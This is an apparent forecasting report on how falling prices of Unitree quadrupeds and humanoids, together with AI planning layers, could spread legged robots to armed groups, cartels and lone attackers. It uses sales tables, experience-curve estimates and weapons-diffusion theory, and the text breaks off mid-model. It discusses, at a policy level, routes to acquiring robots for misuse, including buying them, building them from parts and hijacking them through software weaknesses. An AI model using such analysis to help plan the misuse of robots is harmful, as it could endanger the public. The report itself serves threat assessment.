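# Falling robot prices and the spread of AI-controlled legged robots to non-state actors

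## The machines, the possible users and the question

A legged robot walks, usually on four legs like a dog or on two like a person. A few years ago a good one cost tens of thousands of dollars. In July 2023 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, China, launched a robot dog called the Go2 at a starting price of 9,997 yuan, or about $1,400. Huanqiu's *宇树Unitree Go2四足机器人开启智能新时代,仅售9997元* (2023) reproduces the launch text.

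Non-state actors, meaning people and organisations outside government control, could have bought such robots ever since, but armed groups actually use commercial drones, which are small uncrewed aircraft bought on the civilian market or built from civilian parts. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). The robot dogs with guns that appeared in Haiti's gang war in November 2026 came with the Salvadoran soldiers who were fighting the gangs. Matthews (2026), in *Machine-gun-armed robot dogs appear in El Salvador's Haiti offensive*, found no independent evidence that any of the robots had fired.

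A low price has not been enough so far. Three years may be too short a time to judge. Walking robots may also give these users little that drones don't, in which case a further fall in price would change less than one might expect.

### What the robots can carry, and for how long

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines a robot in its draft vocabulary as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves itself, handles things or positions them. A legged robot travels on legs. A quadruped has four legs, and most people call it a robot dog. A humanoid has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human. The wider term "ground robot" also includes machines on wheels and tracks.

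The Go2 stands 40 cm high and weighs about 15 kg. According to Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, the cheapest version carries about 7 kg, moves at up to 2.5 metres per second (a jogging pace) and runs for one to two hours on a charge. A larger battery, standard on the developer version, lasts two to four hours. These are Unitree's own figures, and the company warns that they vary with the configuration and the setting.

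Spot, the quadruped that the American company Boston Dynamics sells to industry, is heavier, at 33.8 kg. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a maximum recommended load of 20.43 kg and a running time of about 90 minutes, or about 60 when the robot also powers the equipment on its back. The company's sales page, *Spot*, lists a load of only 14 kg, and a buyer should probably plan on the lower number.

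Humanoid robots carry less than four-legged ones. Unitree's G1 is 1.32 m tall and weighs 35 kg, but Unitree rates its arm for a load of about 2 kg. The basic version has no working fingers, and the battery lasts about two hours. *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!*, the Beijing government's announcement of a Unitree shop in the city, describes the four-legged Go2 as able to fetch food deliveries, handle parcels and follow its owner with a load. The humanoids sold there mostly talk and perform.

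Unitree states in its stock-market listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), that quadrupeds bear more weight, balance better and are easier to control and maintain than humanoids. Humanoids have one advantage in principle, because stairs, doors and tools already suit the human body. For the next few years, though, questions about cheap walking robots mainly concern quadrupeds.

Police forces have run into similar limits with their own robots and drones. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said these include short battery life, narrow specialisation and restricted autonomy, according to eucrim's *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*.

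### Remote control, pre-programmed movement and autonomy

With remote control, a person steers the robot while watching through its cameras, and can do so from far away. Undaunted, a security company in Atlanta, has more than 100 robotic devices in the city's suburbs and streets. Matthews reports that human workers operate them remotely, many from the Philippines.

Pre-programmed movement means someone sets the task beforehand and the robot carries it out. A Go2 owner can map an area with the robot's laser scanner and draw a path on the map for the robot to walk. Unitree advertises this as moving "autonomously", but the owner has already made the main decision about where the robot goes.

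Autonomy in ISO's sense is the ability to perform a task from the robot's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. It comes in degrees. A robot that walks round a box on its set path has a little, and one that could search an unfamiliar building for a particular object would have a lot. The cheap machines have little autonomy when they leave the factory. *Unitree designs R1 humanoid robot to be agile and affordable* (Demaitre, 2025) describes the R1, a small humanoid launched at $5,900, as remote-controlled. Unitree told Demaitre that autonomy "requires secondary development", the industry's term for programming that buyers do themselves, and that it would offer a separate educational version for such work.

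A would-be misuser operating a robot by remote control needs a working radio link and must give the robot their full attention. Pre-programmed movement can do without both, but it works badly when there is an unexpected obstacle, such as a van parked across the path. Only a good deal of autonomy would let one person run many robots in unmapped places.

### The layers of a robot, and where AI fits

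Even when an operator steers a legged robot by remote control, software in the robot works out where each foot should land. Engineers therefore describe a robot in layers, and Unitree uses the common Chinese names for them: the body, the "cerebellum" and the "brain".

The body is the frame, the motors and the wiring. The cerebellum is the movement controller, which turns an intended motion into angles and forces at each joint and keeps the machine upright. The brain is the high-level planner, which interprets the scene and the instruction and selects the next action. Suppose an owner asks a robot dog to check whether the back gate is shut. The planner breaks this into steps, such as walking to the gate and taking a picture. The movement controller converts "walk to the gate" into a stream of joint commands, adjusting them whenever a foot slips, and the motors execute them.

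A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, fits most naturally into the planner. In SayCan, an early system from Google, the language model generated possible next steps in words, and the system chose among them using a separate estimate of what the robot could do in its present situation. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that such designs typically depend on skills, and on a link between planning and control, that somebody else has already defined. For example, the language model can use an "open the door" skill only if someone has built it.

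A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers start with a model that can already process images and text, then train it further to match the actions in recordings of experts doing the task. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) represents the trained model as π(a | o, l), the probability of each action a given the observations o (images and joint-sensor readings) and the instruction l. In a hierarchical version, a planner uses o and l to choose a subtask g, such as "go to the gate", and a lower-level model then chooses actions based on g and o.

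Researchers have not settled which arrangement is better. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) notes that most evaluations have tested "flat" systems, in which one model turns instructions directly into movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, describes hierarchical designs as the state of the art. Unitree told investors in 2026 that the industry had not agreed on a technical route.

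The layers matter because someone who buys a Go2 gets the hardest parts ready-made, a body and a movement controller that took years of engineering. The language model then reduces the skill needed for the top layer, planning. Unitree was already advertising this at the 2023 launch, with a GPT language model meant to interpret what the owner wanted. But a better planner doesn't increase the robot's payload or battery life.

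### Who might use them

Organised armed groups are insurgencies, militias and cartels that use violence over a long period, generally to hold territory or to fight a government or a rival. They have steady income, can assign a few members to work on a new weapon for years, and can accept losing many machines. The Islamic State's West African branch is an example. Lawfare dates the earliest reports of its surveillance drones to 2020, its experiments with attack drones to 2022 or 2023, and its first armed drone attack to December 2024. Cheap equipment shortens this development time but does not eliminate it. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* contrasts the TB2, a military drone whose crews need months of training, with the cheaper and more accessible drones that have since lowered the barriers to entry.

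Criminal organisations want money, and most want to avoid fighting an army. Some are very rich and can hire skilled people. They would probably use robots to move goods and keep watch, which is roughly how they already use drones. Rocking Robots' *Europol warns robots and unmanned systems are becoming a new factor* lists smuggling, reconnaissance and interference with security operations among those uses. Criminal organisations are not always distinct from insurgents, since a cartel that fights soldiers for control of a town is also a business, and ACLED counts gangs and cartels together with insurgents.

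A lone attacker has only personal savings and one person's skills, and usually plans a single attack. Price probably constrains lone attackers more than any other group. A cartel can pay $30,000 for a useful machine as easily as $1,600, but for most individuals that difference determines whether they can buy one. Making robots easier to instruct should also help lone attackers more, because they have no engineer. However, one person with one robot gets little practice and no second attempt.

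### How they might get one

The simplest way to get a robot is to buy one. Unitree sells its robots over the counter in Beijing and says it sold more than 33,000 quadrupeds between 2023 and 2025. On the Go2's product page, it asks customers not to make dangerous modifications, but this is only a request. Sellers can, however, refuse a customer, keep records or restrict what the product does. Unitree already limits one function by region. Outside mainland China, the Go2's mobile-network link works only in parts of Asia and in 43 European countries, which don't include Ukraine.

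An armed group could avoid the seller of finished robots by building one from parts, as such groups already do with drones, but a walking robot is much harder to build. Unitree says the field demands expertise in motors, sensors, software and manufacturing, and that one humanoid usually contains more than a thousand precision parts. Unitree is courting investors, so it has reason to make its business sound hard to copy, and a crude robot that only has to work once doesn't need to match a commercial product. Some of the software is free, so the hardware looks like the main obstacle. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* counts 43 open-source projects from the company, including code for motion control.

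The remaining route is to take over somebody else's robot by stealing it, capturing it in a fight or exploiting a weakness in its software. According to Rocking Robots, Europol warns that poor cybersecurity could let attackers manipulate robots remotely or use them for surveillance. Lower prices affect this route only indirectly, by putting more robots in streets, warehouses and homes, where they can be taken.

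### The question to forecast

The question is whether, by a given date, there will be an independently confirmed case of an armed group, a criminal organisation or a lone attacker using a legged robot to scout, carry goods or attack. A forecast needs to specify a date, a user and a use. Asking only whether non-state actors will use legged robots is too loose to be useful, because over a long enough period the answer is almost certainly yes.

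That is nine questions in one, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same answer. A smuggler could be using a robot dog to carry parcels years before a lone attacker uses a humanoid, or may never use one because a van is cheaper.

The word "confirmed" excludes cases like the Haitian footage, which shows robots accompanying troops but does not establish what they did. A first case also differs from regular use. ACLED's figure for drones includes every group that attacked with one at least once, so a group that did so once counts as much as one that flies drones every week. The role of price is a separate question, which depends on whether the same user would have done the same thing if the robot had cost ten times as much.

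Several kinds of evidence bear on this, all of them flawed:

- Robot prices show who can afford a machine. The advertised figure usually belongs to the most basic version, however. Unitree lists the G1 from $13,500 but gives no public price for the edition that users can program.
- The spread of commercial drones is the closest precedent, and it is well documented. It is also lopsided: Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, place more than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks in the Middle East and North Africa.
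- Experiments with AI control of robots measure how much skill a user still needs. Their results age quickly, because the models in a published test may be a generation behind by the time anyone reads it.
- Armies and police forces already use ground robots, which shows what the machines can do outside a laboratory. Much of the footage comes from governments that want to impress somebody.
- Past rules on drones give some idea of what governments and manufacturers can control. Nobody can count the attacks that a rule prevented.
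- Expert forecasts can take in things that no dataset covers. Europol expects criminal use of unmanned systems to grow as hardware gets cheaper, and it may be right, but looking for threats is a police agency's job, and forecasts about robots have had little time to prove right or wrong.

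## What legged robots cost and how far prices may fall

Unitree's quadrupeds sold for an average of 38,600 yuan in 2022. By 2025 the average was 30,300 yuan, about $4,400, and yearly sales had grown almost tenfold. Over roughly the same period, the advertised price of its cheapest robot dog, the Go2, hardly changed.

Prices will probably keep falling, but how far depends on why they have fallen. If a company learns to make the same robot for less, it can usually keep cutting its costs as it makes more of them. Selling smaller robots also lowers the average price, but only until the robots are too small to be useful. A price war can lower prices only until the companies run out of money to sustain it.

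### Average prices and advertised prices

A list price is the advertised price of one model. An average selling price is the revenue from a class of products divided by the number sold, so it can fall when customers choose cheaper models, even if list prices stay the same.

Unitree published its sales figures in two drafts of its prospectus. The March 2026 draft covers 2022 to September 2025, and Unitree added full-year figures for 2025 in a later draft that spring.

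| Period | Quadrupeds sold | Average price (yuan) | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | 0 | – |
| 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 5 | 593,400 |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 410 | 260,700 |
| January to September 2025 | 17,946 | 27,200 | 3,551 | 167,600 |
| All of 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 5,215 | 166,400 |

The average price can change sharply with the mix of robots sold. The last two rows overlap, and subtracting one from the other leaves 5,091 quadrupeds sold between October and December 2025 at an average of about 41,000 yuan, more than the 2022 average. Unitree probably sold a larger share of big industrial robots in those months, because it says customers with annual budgets tend to buy or approve purchases in the fourth quarter. It is unlikely to have raised its prices by half in one autumn.

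List prices vary much more widely. Boston Dynamics put Spot on general sale in 2020 at $74,500. Unitree's Go1, from 2021, cost about $2,700, according to *Unitree Robotics files for $610 million IPO as humanoid robot sales surge*, an article on the minor industry site Robotics Press. The humanoid prices below come mostly from *Humanoid Robots*, Gasgoo's survey of the Chinese market.

| Robot | Maker | Type | Lowest list price |
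|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Boston Dynamics | Quadruped | $74,500 (2020) |
| Go1 | Unitree | Quadruped | about $2,700 |
| Go2 | Unitree | Quadruped | 9,997 yuan (2023), still just under 10,000 (2026) |
| H1 | Unitree | Humanoid | 650,000 yuan (2023) |
| G1 | Unitree | Humanoid | 99,000 yuan (2024), 85,000 (2026) |
| R1 | Unitree | Humanoid | 39,900 yuan (2025), 29,900 (June 2026) |
| Bumi | Noetix Robotics | Humanoid | 9,998 yuan (limited-time offer) |

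The Go2 matters most for misuse because it is the cheapest quadruped here that can carry a useful load. It launched at its current low price in 2023. Newer models are not always cheaper. In November 2026 Unitree and Star Plus Legend Holdings, a company listed in Hong Kong, launched a collectible robot dog at 43,900 yuan, more than four times the price of a basic Go2. It weighs about 19 kg and moves at up to 2 metres per second, and the makers took an order for 1,000 on the first day, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026). It is no faster than the Go2, and its buyers were paying for a celebrity tie-in.

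Industrial quadrupeds remain expensive even in China. DEEP Robotics, a rival of Unitree based in the same city, sold 4,195 quadruped and wheel-legged robots from 2023 to 2025. Dividing its total revenue for those years, as listed in Unitree's prospectus, by the number of robots sold gives an upper limit of about 117,000 yuan for the average price, roughly four times Unitree's average.

The best-known recent price cut was to the R1. In June 2026 Unitree lowered the robot's starting price by 25 percent, from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,350), and began selling it for immediate delivery, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). The aim was to make the robot easier for developers and schools to afford, according to coverage of Unitree's announcement. However, the prospectus, which predates the cut, already lists a version called the R1 Air from 29,900 yuan,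 so the lowest price for an R1 may not have changed.

The R1 will lower Unitree's average humanoid price whatever happens to its own list price. *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (中国基金报, 2026) describes it as a cheap volume model that draws people to Unitree's platform, not as the main source of humanoid revenue. If Unitree had sold one extra R1 at 29,900 yuan for every humanoid it sold in 2025, with all other prices unchanged, its average price would have been about 98,000 yuan, 41 percent lower than it was.

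### Why prices fell

Unitree attributes its low costs mainly to designing and making its own core parts, including the motors, motor controllers, laser scanners and reducers (the gears between a motor and a joint). Its humanoids share some of these parts with its robot dogs, so the first humanoids benefited from years of robot-dog production. Unitree outsources simpler jobs, such as injection moulding and winding wire onto motors, which made up only 3.5 percent of its costs in 2025.

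Parts from outside suppliers have become cheaper too, mainly because Chinese firms now make components that robot makers used to import. A humanoid can need many harmonic reducers, which are compact gears for robot joints. Each costs 2,000 to 3,000 yuan from a Japanese brand such as Harmonic Drive and 800 to 1,500 yuan from a Chinese one, according to analysis that Gasgoo cites.

Making more robots also lowers the cost of each. Dividing Unitree's production labour bill by the number of robots it sold gives about 3,900 yuan per robot in 2023 and about 1,900 yuan in 2025, ignoring the components it sells separately. Unitree used very little equipment to do this. The machinery it owned at the end of 2025 had cost 13 million yuan in total, about as much as it earned from 430 average quadrupeds. Its new factory is supposed to bring more automation, but materials now make up 82 percent of production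 costs, so even eliminating all labour and factory overhead would cut the cost of a typical robot by less than a fifth.

All of this makes robots cheaper to produce, but much of the apparent collapse in humanoid prices is due to the robots becoming smaller and weaker. Unitree's H1 of 2023 is a full-size machine with powerful joints. The G1 is smaller and less athletic, and the R1 is smaller and lighter still, at about 25 kg. The Bumi stands 94 cm tall and weighs 12 kg, and Gasgoo describes it as fit for companionship and programming lessons but not for complex industrial work. It costs 98 percent less than an H1 but could not replace one for anyone who needed an H1.

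Competition has also helped lower prices. Unitree told investors that it cut its humanoid prices in 2025 to defend its market position as more companies entered, after considering its costs and profit margins.

Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker, allows a cleaner comparison because it reports the average price of a single series. The average price of its full-size Kuavo fell 25.6 percent, from about 414,000 yuan in 2024 to about 308,000 yuan in 2025. According to Gasgoo, Leju attributes the fall mainly to Chinese-made core parts, a better-optimised structure and closer work with suppliers. But a series can contain several versions, so part of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper ones.

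Prices can also fall faster than production costs. Leju's company-wide gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 44.3 to 40.8 percent. If the same margins applied to the Kuavo, the cost of making one fell by about 21 percent. Unitree's cost per humanoid fell by 23 percent in the same year, while its average price fell by 36 percent. These figures cover only two companies, but a fall of about a fifth in a year is a more believable measure of progress in making humanoids than the drop in price from 650,000 yuan to 9,998.

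### The experience curve

An experience curve is the regularity that the cost of making something falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output to date doubles. Workers get faster, engineers find parts they can leave out, and suppliers offer better terms on larger orders. Forecasters often use prices instead, because companies seldom publish their costs. The formula is then

P = P₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

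Here Q₀ is the number of units made up to some starting date and P₀ is the price at that date. P is the price once the total has reached Q. The exponent b determines how steeply the price falls. Each doubling of Q multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so the fraction by which the price falls per doubling, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b).

Unitree does not publish a learning rate, so the rates that follow are calculations from its sales figures. Counting from 2022, Unitree had sold 2,403 quadrupeds by the end of that year, at an average of 38,600 yuan. By September 2025 the total was 2,403 + 3,121 + 7,136 + 17,946 = 30,606, and the average price was 27,200 yuan. Output had therefore grown 12.7 times, which is 3.67 doublings, while the price had fallen to 0.705 of its starting level. The exponent is

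b = −ln(0.705) / ln(12.7) = 0.138

and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.138), or about 9 percent.

At the end of 2024, the total for humanoids was 415, and the average price for the year was 260,700 yuan. By September 2025, the total had reached 3,966 and the price had fallen 36 percent to 167,600 yuan. The total therefore doubled 3.26 times, which gives a learning rate of about 13 percent.

Curves like this have predicted the costs of other technologies fairly well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas against past costs and output for 62 technologies. The experience curve gave the best forecasts, though assuming that costs fall by a constant percentage each year worked almost as well. But four average prices from one robot maker are a much weaker basis for a curve than a long series of costs for an established product.

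The robot data allow one small test of the same kind. Fitting the curve to quadruped sales in 2022 and 2024 gives a learning rate of 7 percent. Given the sales that followed, the curve predicts an average price of 28,900 yuan for 2025, about 5 percent below the actual price. For the first nine months of the year, it predicts 29,400 yuan, which is 8 percent too high. The errors are small because the forecast covers only a year ahead.

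### How fragile the fit is

Extending the quadruped calculation by three months, to the end of 2025, raises total sales to 35,697 and the average price to 30,300 yuan, and cuts the learning rate from 9 percent to 6. This change comes from the mix of models sold, which shows that the 9 percent rate also partly reflected the mix.

The learning rate also depends on the starting total. Unitree has sold quadrupeds since 2017, so its total at the end of 2022 was higher than 2,403. If it had sold, for illustration, 3,000 before 2022, its total would have doubled fewer times by September 2025, and the learning rate over that period would be 12 percent rather than 9. Unitree's own sales may also not be the right measure, because its suppliers learn from other robot makers' orders too, and makers of batteries and electronics learn from making parts for cars, phones and drones.

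The five humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 are not a sound baseline for estimating the learning rate. Unitree warns that they are not comparable with later sales, because humanoids were so scarce then that it could charge about eight times what they cost to make. Starting from them gives a learning rate of about 12 percent, which is close to the other estimate only by coincidence. More than six of the doublings in that calculation took place between the fifth robot and the 415th.

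Another problem is that the curve is meant to describe costs, and Unitree's prices have not followed its costs. Unitree reports the total production cost of the robots it sold, so dividing that total by the number sold gives a cost per robot.

| Year | Cost per quadruped (yuan) | Quadruped gross margin | Cost per humanoid (yuan) | Humanoid gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,500 | 43.7% | 73,200 | 87.7% |
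| 2024 | 15,600 | 51.7% | 80,100 | 69.3% |
| 2025 | 13,100 | 56.7% | 61,300 | 63.2% |

Unitree's average cost of making a quadruped fell by 39 percent from 2023 to 2025, while the average price fell by only 21 percent. Unitree kept the difference as profit, and the gross margin of its whole business rose from 44 percent to 60 percent. The learning rate, the percentage decline with each doubling of cumulative production, was about 17 percent for quadruped costs, twice the rate for prices.

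The fit to costs, which gives the higher number, is also shaky because it rests on only three data points. The learning rate was about 23 percent between 2023 and 2024 but only 11 percent between 2024 and 2025. The data are consistent with either learning slowing down or Unitree selling more of its large robots in 2025.

Humanoid prices, by contrast, fell faster than costs from 2024 to the end of 2025, by about 11 percent per doubling compared with about 7 percent, so Unitree's margin shrank. This is what one would expect when many companies rush into a market where one had been earning very large profits.

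### What another halving would take

For the price to halve, output has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b). A small change in the learning rate changes this factor greatly. The table starts from the 35,697 quadrupeds that Unitree had sold by the end of 2025. Its last column assumes that annual sales double each year, which is slower than they grew in 2024 and 2025.

| Learning rate | Growth in total output needed | Total quadrupeds sold by then | Year reached |
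|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 2,200 times | 79 million | 2036 |
| 9% | about 150 times | 5.5 million | 2032 |
| 13% | about 35 times | 1.2 million | 2030 |
| 20% | about 9 times | 310,000 | 2028 |

Twenty percent is roughly the long-run rate for solar panels, and no robot price in Unitree's figures has fallen that quickly. The years are also optimistic. If quadruped sales grew by 56 percent every year, as Unitree's revenue did in the first nine months of 2026, the 9 percent case would take until about 2036.

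Prices could also fall if manufacturers accepted lower margins. Unitree could halve the average price of its quadrupeds to 15,100 yuan and still cover the production cost of 13,100 yuan, with a gross margin of 13 percent. It would lose money overall, because research and selling costs took 27 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It could bear a smaller cut. Four Chinese competitors that Unitree lists in its prospectus had an average gross margin of 44 percent in 2025. At that margin, Unitree's average quadruped would sell for about 23,600 yuan, 22 percent less than its actual average price.

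Unitree's quarterly gross margin fell from 58.4 percent to 50.6 percent during the first three quarters of 2026. If costs and the mix of models stayed the same, that drop would mean prices fell by about 16 percent, but more expensive parts or a shift to less profitable robots could also have lowered the margin. The pressure extends to quadrupeds, which several new companies now make as well, and the prices of some humanoid models are falling (胡, 2026, *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*).

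Combining estimates of cost and margin gives a more realistic price forecast than fitting a curve to prices. If Unitree's total quadruped output doubles twice more, to about 143,000, its margin settles at 44 percent, and its costs fall by 17 percent per doubling, the average price would fall by 46 percent, to about 16,300 yuan. If costs fall by 11 percent per doubling, the more recent rate, the price would fall by 38 percent, to about 18,700 yuan. At present growth rates, either drop could happen by about 2028. Both estimates assume that customers keep buying the same mix of large and small robots, which they probably won't.

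GGII, a Chinese research firm that Unitree cites, expects companies to sell 605,700 humanoids worldwide in 2030, including 271,200 in China for nearly 38 billion yuan. That is about 140,000 yuan per robot in China, only 16 percent below Unitree's average price in 2025. The experience curve implies a much bigger drop. If worldwide shipments rose steadily from around 15,500 in 2025 to GGII's figure, cumulative output would grow about 65-fold, and a learning rate of 13 percent would cut the price by more than half. GGII may expect buyers to move to larger and more capable machines, or it may have guessed value and volume separately.

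Dong Kai, a technology director at a research institute under China's industry ministry, relayed a forecast at the other extreme. Gasgoo quotes him as saying that the cost of parts for joint modules had fallen by 30 to 40 percent, and that foreign institutions expected it to fall by 80 to 100 percent within two or three years, although a 100 percent fall would make the parts free. Dong doubted the forecast because he thought output was still too low for costs to fall quickly. Unitree similarly states in its prospectus that costs across the industry have fallen less steeply than expected because large-scale supply chains do not yet exist.

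Companies outside the present group of robot makers could raise output greatly. According to 环球网's *宇树科技冲A前夕*, Unitree names Tesla's next humanoid, Optimus Gen-3, as a direct competitor, and Tesla has begun trial production and plans capacity for one million a year. By comparison, companies worldwide shipped between 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids in 2025. Planned capacity is a poor guide to actual production, but if Tesla built even a tenth of that number in a year, suppliers of motors and gears would gain as much experience as they would in several years at the 2025 rate.

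For someone who wants to misuse a robot, falling average prices matter most for the more capable models, since a robot that can carry 20 kg or work all afternoon still costs far more than a Go2. Halving the price of a basic Go2 would save only about $700, which might sway a lone attacker but would hardly matter to an armed group unless it planned to lose many robots.

### What could stop the fall

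Rising parts prices are the most direct threat to further falls in robot prices. Since materials make up 82 percent of production costs, a 10 percent rise in Unitree's materials prices would add about 8 percent to the cost of a robot, or roughly 1,100 yuan for an average quadruped. At the 17 percent learning rate, that would cancel about half the savings from doubling cumulative production. Unitree reports that parts prices were broadly stable from 2023 to 2025, but in 2022 it stockpiled components to protect itself against market swings.

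Tariffs would have a more local effect. An American tariff raises the price in the United States, where it might deter a lone attacker, but not in Lagos or Bogotá. It would affect other countries only indirectly, if lost American sales slowed Unitree's growth and with it the fall in costs. Exports are large enough for that to matter. Overseas customers provided 44 percent of Unitree's main revenue in 2025, and the company warned investors that American tariffs or technology export restrictions could hurt those sales, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). China shipped more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic" robots abroad in the first half of 2026, according to customs data in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector*.

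The price war could end if some companies leave the market. Most of Unitree's competitors lose money, and UBTech, a humanoid company with more revenue than Unitree, lost more than 700 million yuan in 2025 before one-off items. These firms depend on investors. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese regulators had informally slowed some humanoid makers' stock-market listings, although one large brokerage said it had received no such guidance. Unitree listed in August and had 7.35 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, so it can keep prices low for longer than most of its rivals and raise them once some of those rivals have gone.

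In the short run, a shake-out would make robots cheaper, because failing companies would sell their stock and customers would sell machines they no longer want. Gasgoo reports clearance sales of second-hand research prototypes at "50,000 yuan per carload". Some of those will be broken or unsupported, but a forecast based only on the price of new robots will leave out second-hand ones.

Weak demand is probably the most serious risk, because the experience curve lowers costs only while output keeps growing. Sales currently look healthy. Unitree's target for 2026 is 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids, according to CnTechPost. Counterpoint, a market research firm, estimates that Unitree shipped more than 7,000 in the first half of the year and its rival AgiBot about 9,700.

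Repeat orders are less certain. According to Counterpoint, performances, data collection and research accounted for more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in those six months. Factories took about 13 percent and warehouses about 5 percent. A university or a dance troupe needs only a few robots, whereas a factory that finds them profitable might want hundreds. Analysts cited by 环球网 describe most current orders as trial purchases. The daily rent for a humanoid has also dropped, from tens of thousands of yuan in early 2025 to a few thousand, according to Gasgoo. Unitree warns that falling rental demand could lead manufacturers to compete on price.

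Weak demand would therefore lower prices at first, as makers tried to clear their stock. After that it would hold prices up, because suppliers would have no reason to expand and makers would build too few robots to get much better at making them. The available figures suggest quadrupeds are less exposed to weak demand than humanoids. Quadrupeds already have paying users in power-line and plant inspection, and Unitree sold more than four times as many quadrupeds as humanoids in 2025.

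## What theories of weapons diffusion say about price

A Go2 robot dog costs about as much as a good camera drone, but armed groups have taken up drones and not robot dogs, so something other than price must affect what they adopt.

Scholars who study how weapons spread disagree about how much price matters. Some expect almost anything cheap, simple and openly sold to reach violent groups eventually. Others think the machine is easy to get, but that most groups lack the organisation to use it well or a good reason to want it.

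### Cheap, simple and openly sold

In *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) argues that ordinary people now have access to means of violence that only states used to possess, including robots, autonomous systems and AI. She thinks governments are failing to stop the spread. She also argues that advances in technology change warfare most when they change who can use the technology, so cheap, simple products worry her more than advanced ones.

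Cronin's main historical cases are dynamite and the AK-47 rifle. She argues that both inadvertently spurred terrorist and insurgent movements that killed millions. Dynamite was a commercial product for mining and construction, whereas the AK-47 spread largely because the Soviet Union and its allies made it in huge numbers and gave many away. The rifles they gave away are poor evidence about the effect of price.

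Both cases are also technologies that spread. Measuring how much a low price matters would require studying cheap, simple products that violent groups ignored as well, and there must be thousands of them.

### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gives price a smaller role. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he sets out adoption-capacity theory, under which anyone adopting a new way of fighting needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to suit.

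In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) calls the money needed to adopt a military technology "financial intensity". It depends on the unit cost and on whether the technology has civilian uses. Commercial products spread faster because civilian customers have already paid for the factories and research. The other requirement, organisational capital, is everything apart from technology that makes a force effective, such as doctrine, education and training.

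Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) tests the theory on non-state actors using suicide bombing, which is cheap but demands a great deal of an organisation. It cites an estimate of $150 for the hardware in one attack, so almost any group could have afforded an attack, but most never adopted the method. Horowitz argues that older groups found the change harder because they had settled habits and leaders whose standing depended on other methods.

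Horowitz started with 823 groups and kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Among religiously motivated groups, the estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60 percent in the first five years of a group's existence, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. Among other groups, it never exceeded 7.5 percent. He thinks religious networks carried the know-how from one group to another. Al-Qaeda, for example, had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah.

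Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who also study military technology, dispute this result. Horowitz measured a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a year counts as 23 years old. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli point out that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the September 11 attacks. These groups may have adopted the method because it was prominent when they formed, rather than because young organisations are flexible.

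Their other objection matters more for robots. Horowitz assumed that every group had an interest in the new method, so he treated every group that did not adopt it as unable to, when some may not have wanted it. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, the age effect lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that most such attacks hit fixed targets like police stations, so a count of armoured vehicles measures the wrong thing. Gilli and Gilli concede that the measure is imperfect. Their general point still holds, because a group that doesn't use robot dogs may be able to but not want to.

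### Supporting systems

For drones, Gilli and Gilli agree with Horowitz that organisation is a serious obstacle. Their article *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) questions the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. They argue that a drone is useful in war only as part of a system of infrastructure, trained people and other military equipment, and that this system is much harder to acquire than the aircraft. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) adds that basic countermeasures, such as rifle fire and off-the-shelf software, worked against most drones at the time.

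In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli also predicted that drone strikes "would still not proliferate". They were writing mainly about states and about large, advanced aircraft, so the hundreds of non-state groups in ACLED's count do not plainly refute them. Armed groups took up small commercial drones, which need far less support.

The prediction failed for non-state actors because they found a way to use drones without most of the supporting system. The same could happen with robots. A smuggler could use a robot dog to deliver a parcel without the data links to aircraft and artillery that an army might want.

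The supporting-systems argument still applies to what groups achieve with a weapon. A weapon can spread to hundreds of groups without making many of them much stronger. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued in a later article that drones have not revolutionized war.

### A price-threshold model

A simple model shows where these theories disagree. Suppose a group wants to keep n robots in use for a year, and expects to lose and replace L of them. Each robot costs P. Training costs T, and support, which includes operators' pay, repairs and communications, costs S. The total cost for the year is

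C = P × (n + L) + T + S

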